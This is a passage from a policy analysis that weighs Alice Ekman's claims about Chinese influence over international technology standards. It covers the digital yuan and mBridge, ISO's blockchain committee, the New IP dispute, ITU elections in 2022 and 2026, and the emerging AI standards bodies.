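mBridge went further. It began in February 2021 as a joint project of the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, and Saudi Arabia joined later. It lets banks settle international payments directly in central banks' digital currencies instead of through the usual chain of intermediary banks. By 2025 it was a "minimum viable product", a basic version that works. This supports Ekman's view that some governments would be interested. But mBridge belongs to several central banks, and China has to agree its rules with them, so it isn't a case of others adopting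 a Chinese design because it came first. Like Ekman, CSIS does not expect such projects to displace the dollar soon.

The digital yuan is still changing. The brief mentioned a possible nationwide launch in time for the Beijing Winter Olympics in February 2022. In January 2026, a column in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai described a move from "digital cash" to "digital deposit money". Other countries can hardly use the design as a reference while its makers are still changing what kind of money it is.

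Ekman's summary presents the digital yuan as a financial application of blockchain, but Yicai describes a hybrid architecture and suggests that China's trials show a digital currency need not be built on blockchain. If so, even a great success for the digital yuan would be little evidence of who leads in blockchain standards.

### ISO's blockchain committee

Australia, not China, moved first in the standards bodies. It proposed an ISO committee on blockchain in April 2016, and ISO approved the committee that September and gave Australia the secretariat, according to Standards Australia, the country's national standards body. The first chair, Craig Dunn, was also Australian, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The committee, TC 307, had been working for more than three years when China launched its national committee. By 2020 more than 50 countries were taking part in TC 307,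 according to slides by Dunn (2020). EU Cyber Direct considered it arguably the most relevant forum for blockchain standards in the world.

China led an international research group, created in 2018, on standards for blockchain and the Internet of Things, and CSIS reports that a proposal led by Tencent became the first blockchain standard adopted at the UN. But TC 307 wrote the basic documents on which later standards build. These include ISO's vocabulary (2024), which defines the terms and replaced a first edition from 2020, and its reference architecture (2022), which describes the parts of a blockchain system and how they relate. StandICT.eu lists a British expert, Geoffrey Goodell, as convenor, or leader of the drafting group, for both.

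ISO is now revising both documents. This makes Ekman's advice easier to follow, because a government that cares how "blockchain" is defined can send experts to the group rewriting the definition. This route would be slower than an EU declaration but would reach more countries.

ISO lists 14 published TC 307 documents in force and 22 in preparation. The list omits the country behind each text, so it cannot be used to count those that began as Chinese drafts. But the subjects do not suggest that the committee has adopted Beijing's idea of blockchain. The texts in preparation include one on decentralised identity systems and one on the governance of decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that run themselves through shared code without central management. The Cyberspace Administration seems unlikely to have asked for the second text.

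On the evidence up to 2026, the forecast in Ekman's summary was wrong about standards. China had no lead at ISO for competitors to overcome, because they had started earlier and already held the important posts. Her description of China's intentions was accurate, and Chinese proposals are now arriving. In August 2026 ISO accepted a China-led project for a standard on blockchain as a service, according to *China-Led Blockchain Standard Becomes an ISO Project* (Li, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV. The term covers platforms like the BSN, where customers rent a blockchain instead of building their own. In the same month National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported the publication of a China-led international standard on the use of smart-city data.

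The blockchain project is the strongest evidence so far for Ekman's mechanism. Chinese companies and agencies have run such platforms for years, and China now leads the drafting of the rules for them. The standard is meant to cover how operators build and run the network, manage smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), and handle data access, privacy and security compliance. A preference for state access could enter the text through the rules on data access, privacy and security compliance. Experts from Germany, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan, Portugal and Uganda will take part in the drafting, and the draft still has to pass ISO's votes.

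CCTV also says that the standard should make it easier for customers to switch platforms. Ekman's argument starts from customers' dependence on their first supplier. If switching does become easier, that dependence will weaken, and Chinese platforms will need other ways to keep their foreign customers.

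## Whether partner countries give China influence over ITU and AI standards

The China-led standard for blockchain services still needs other countries' votes at ISO. Ekman's third claim is that China's partners can provide this kind of support. It comes from her study *China and the Battle of Coalitions* (2022), which mentions technical standards only occasionally.

### The circle of friends

In Ekman's account, the Chinese leadership thinks that China should lead the world in setting norms and that the West built the present institutions without giving China enough say. China refuses to form alliances, partly because an ally may ask for troops or money, and prefers looser partnerships. It expects its partners to support its position on Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea, or at least not to criticise it. Countries that join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme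 of infrastructure and cooperation agreements abroad, may get loans, technology or easier access to senior officials.

China had to learn how to build coalitions. Marc Limon of the Universal Rights Group, who follows the UN's human rights work, told Ekman that China used to be "just really bad at it", and recalled a failed Chinese amendment in 2011. From about 2012, Chinese diplomats began attending meetings of every size and launching their own initiatives. By 2020 China led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, including the ITU. Most UN agencies have signed agreements or letters of intent on the Belt and Road.

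Ekman says little about the ITU. She writes that China and Russia are promoting initiatives there to reform internet governance, and cites their joint statement of February 2022, in which they ask for a larger role for the ITU and reject any limit on their right to regulate "national segments of the Internet". The statement is good evidence of a shared aim, but Ekman doesn't trace any proposal to a decision.

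According to Ekman, between 50 and 70 countries support Beijing on Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but only about 20 belong to the core group around China and Russia. About half of the UN's members avoid taking sides and decide issue by issue. India, for example, opposes any mention of the Belt and Road in UN texts but can be closer to China on climate or human rights. Some diplomats resent Chinese pressure, and some governments have been surprised to find themselves on Beijing's published lists of supporters.

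Support for China on Hong Kong and Xinjiang may not carry over to technical standards. The countries that backed a statement on Xinjiang in July 2020 include Burundi, the Comoros, South Sudan and Solomon Islands. Signing such a statement takes no technical expertise and has few consequences for a government, but a new network standard could force its country's operators to replace equipment.

### New IP and the limits of a majority

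The ITU's procedures also limit what a large coalition can do. A single member state can block a text with policy consequences, so 70 partner countries cannot push one through. A coalition's size matters more in elections, and at treaty conferences when consensus fails.

Even at the ITU, a majority may not get what it wants. In 2012, 89 governments signed a revised version of the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on how national networks work together. Another 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not sign, largely because they thought the text could lead to government control of the internet, so the new treaty did not bind them.

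New IP is the best-known test of Chinese influence over ITU standards. Huawei presented it in September 2019 with Chinese network operators and China's industry ministry. Today's Internet Protocol gives each connected device a numerical address and forwards data in packets, without guaranteeing when they will arrive. Huawei argued that remote surgery, holographic calls and automated factories would need guaranteed arrival times. Its design would have allowed addresses of different lengths and let packets carry instructions on how the network should handle them.

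Critics saw a political risk in the design. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that it included a command that would let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from an address. Huawei replied that it was only trying to meet technical needs. Russia supported the proposal, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden were among those that opposed it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write the internet's core protocols, told the ITU that the existing protocols could be extended and that it saw no case for a new design.

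ITU members never agreed to start work on New IP. The assembly that sets the ITU's standards programme, postponed from 2020 to March 2022, ended without a mandate for it. Huawei later promoted some of the same aims through IPv6+, a set of extensions to the current internet protocol, which critics called a rebranding.

Houlin Zhao of China was the ITU's secretary-general throughout this dispute. If senior posts and friendly governments could turn a Chinese proposal into a standard, New IP had a better chance than most. But it was unusually ambitious and drew attention from foreign ministries and newspapers, so its failure is weaker evidence about the hundreds of narrower proposals that only specialists read.

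### The elections of 2022 and 2026

In September 2022, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, defeated Rashid Ismailov of Russia in the election to succeed Zhao. She had worked at the ITU for 28 years, according to the news report *ITU gets its first female leader… and she's American*. The vote was 139 to 25, with 172 states voting, according to the official result from the ITU (2022). Ismailov's 25 votes are close to Ekman's estimate of about 20 core supporters, and far below the 50 to 70 that support Beijing on Xinjiang. The ballot was secret and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the vote is a poor measure of China's own support, but it suggests that countries friendly to China do not automatically support Russia, its main partner.

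Bogdan-Martin won a second term unopposed in Doha in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, reports that Seizo Onoe of Japan will head the standardisation bureau and that Estonia's Nele Leosk unexpectedly beat the Zimbabwean head of the development bureau. A Frenchman and a Bahraini hold the other two senior posts. Member states again kept Russia out of leadership positions, but China won seats on both the Council and the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the rules on radio frequencies.

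China therefore remains an accepted member of the ITU's governing bodies, while Russia does not. This complicates Ekman's account of a joint effort, because a close partner that most members refuse to elect is of limited use to China there. China's two seats don't give it control over standards either, because the study groups draft and approve them.

Alexander concludes that the United States has largely prevailed and that open battles over internet governance seem to be fading. She managed the end of American government oversight of the internet's naming system, so she is well informed but also has a stake in the outcome. She was writing a week before the conference ended. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists proposals in Doha on internet identifiers, domain name security and the economics of connecting networks, and says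 some members wanted to reopen negotiations on the 2012 treaty. It is too early to call the dispute over, because the ITU's closing announcement does not explain what happened to these proposals and only authorised users can read the provisional final texts.

### Beijing's case for an equal say

China presents its role at the ITU differently. *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report on the Council election by the state news agency Xinhua, says China has sat on the Council since 1972 and wants an "open and inclusive" system of standards. It describes the re-election of Cheng Jianjun, a Chinese radio expert due to chair the Radio Regulations Board in 2027, as recognition of his impartiality. Chinese diplomats also call for the "democratisation of international relations", and Ekman explains that they mean a larger role for developing and non-Western states.

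A government that joined the system late, and whose companies hold few patents, can reasonably prefer a body where it has a formal say. At the ITU, Kenya has the same vote as the United States. Rich countries hold many of the leadership posts at ISO and the IEC. Anyone can join the IETF's discussions, but in practice this takes time, good English and an employer willing to pay. The latest elections strengthen the argument, because no African now holds one of the five senior posts.

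The argument is weaker as a case for state control than as a case for wider representation. Giving every state the right to regulate its own part of the internet would increase governments' power over their citizens without bringing more African engineers into the drafting groups. China also has far more engineers and money than most of the countries it speaks for, so Chinese companies and ministries would probably benefit sooner than latecomers if more standards work moved to the ITU.

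### Two technology systems

In her 2019 study of smart cities, Ekman expected two kinds to develop, one Chinese and one Western, with separate norms and standards. In 2022 she added that sanctions could cause a wider split. She suggested that countries under Western sanctions might jointly promote alternative standards in finance, logistics, military equipment or space technology. She reasoned that a government that can suddenly lose access to a payment network has good reason to want another one, even if it is worse.

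The last chapter of the coalition study extends these ideas to 2027 in a scenario that Ekman labels fictitious. In it, UN votes have become tests of loyalty and the uncommitted group has shrunk. China promotes its standards at ISO, often together with Russia. Chinese and Western 5G and submarine cable networks are no longer compatible, and Europe has two systems of standards, because the EU mainly uses European, American and South Korean technology while its neighbours mainly use Chinese technology.

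The scenario has a year left to run, and it was right about some of the politics, including Italy's departure from the Belt and Road in 2023. But the split in formal standards that Ekman imagined has not happened so far. According to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), 179 states agreed in Doha on common priorities, including the secure and interoperable use of AI and AI-enabled "smart sustainable cities". The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which sets out the EU's position before the conference, supports a single global framework for 6G, developed with 3GPP, where Huawei is a leading contributor. The scenario also assumed that Europe and the United States would grow closer. Alexander describes their relations as strained, although they cooperated at the ITU.

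Governments can easily make a general commitment to interoperability, however, and products can become incompatible even when formal standards do not diverge. After American restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, the company developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS. The version it released in 2024 no longer runs Android apps. This resembles the separate worlds of devices and apps in Ekman's scenario, and the restrictions were the direct cause.

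These restrictions also threatened the standards bodies, because American companies were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei in a working group, and some held back. Washington was willing to cut Huawei off from American products, but it did not want a separate set of standards, and it feared that Huawei would shape the standards without them if American companies stayed away. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its rules to let the companies take part.

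John Seaman's 2020 study for Ifri describes what has happened since better than Ekman's scenario does. He sees China following two tracks. It cooperates inside the existing bodies, and it also uses exports and bilateral agreements in a way that could lead to a system centred on China. China does not have to choose between them. Ekman's main chapters are closer to Seaman's view than her scenario is. In those chapters, she writes that Beijing wants to change institutions from within whenever possible and adds new initiatives alongside them. China has little reason to give up the cooperative track as long as it brings Chinese companies royalties and customers in rich countries.

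### Standards for artificial intelligence

Ekman has written about AI mainly as a product that Chinese companies sell, such as the face-recognition systems in her smart-city study. Her coalition study lists AI among the technologies that can tie authoritarian governments to China. In the 2027 scenario, China and Russia promote new norms for AI at the UN, an idea she takes from their joint statement. Others have raised the more specific concerns about AI standards.

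The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. According to the newspaper, governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Human rights lawyers objected that some drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended how to use the systems. Specifying image formats helps cameras and databases work together, but listing the monitoring of employees as a normal use may influence what a ministry thinks it should buy.

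These proposals are better evidence for Ekman's claim than New IP, but their sponsors don't need a coalition, because routine technical texts at the ITU pass unless another delegation notices and cares enough to object. Partner countries become important later, when they write the standard into a tender or a regulation. This can benefit Chinese suppliers even if China's government never asked anyone for a vote.

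It is hard to tell how often this happens. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. They cover subjects such as image coding, 5G network management, smart cities and the security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The ITU does not say who proposed them or which countries use them. The number of national regulations and public tenders that cite Chinese-led texts would be a much better measure of influence than the number of texts.

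Much of the general work on AI standards takes place outside the ITU, in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC. It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. The American national body, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time, so each side could point to the other's influence. The committee has since published a common vocabulary for AI (2022) and a standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems (2023), which auditors can use to certify companies. Friendly countries could help China more here than at the ITU, because national bodies vote on the standards. But only the committee's participating members count towards the two-thirds majority, and many of Beijing's supporters at the UN have few AI specialists to send.

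China is following both of Seaman's tracks in AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. But the action plan that China published at the same time gives the ITU, ISO and the IEC a central role in AI standards. The new organisation could become a place where countries agree on positions before votes in other bodies, or where officials are trained to use Chinese systems, both of which Ekman describes in other fields.

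National and regional rules may divide AI standards more than rival international bodies do. China's compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The EU has asked its own standards organisations to write specifications that companies can use to show they comply with its AI Act. The ITU, ISO and IEC now run a shared database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, which should make overlaps easier to find. But a company that sells in both China and the EU will still have to meet two sets of legal requirements.

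### Ekman's advice on the Global Gateway

Ekman recommends that the EU quickly carry out its Global Gateway, a programme to mobilise up to €300 billion for infrastructure abroad between 2021 and 2027. By offering competitive and interoperable telecoms networks, the EU could also spread technical norms compatible with democratic values. She adds that this would not be enough, and that European diplomats should also look for support beyond their usual like-minded partners and make room for countries that don't want to choose between Washington and Beijing. She thinks Europeans could learn to anticipate Chinese diplomats' methods, because these tend to be the same across organisations.

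The advice on infrastructure is the stronger part. If partner countries matter mostly because they buy equipment and adopt standards, a good European offer will do more than another joint statement. But the offer has to be affordable, and Ekman acknowledges that Chinese suppliers are often very competitive on price.

Ekman's diplomatic advice has been harder to carry out. The Council's position for Doha promises coordination with like-minded partners, "including in developing countries", which is narrower than she proposed. Leosk's victory was a success for Europe, but it removed the only African from the ITU's senior leadership. The bureau she will lead works mainly with developing countries, whose governments the EU would need to win over.
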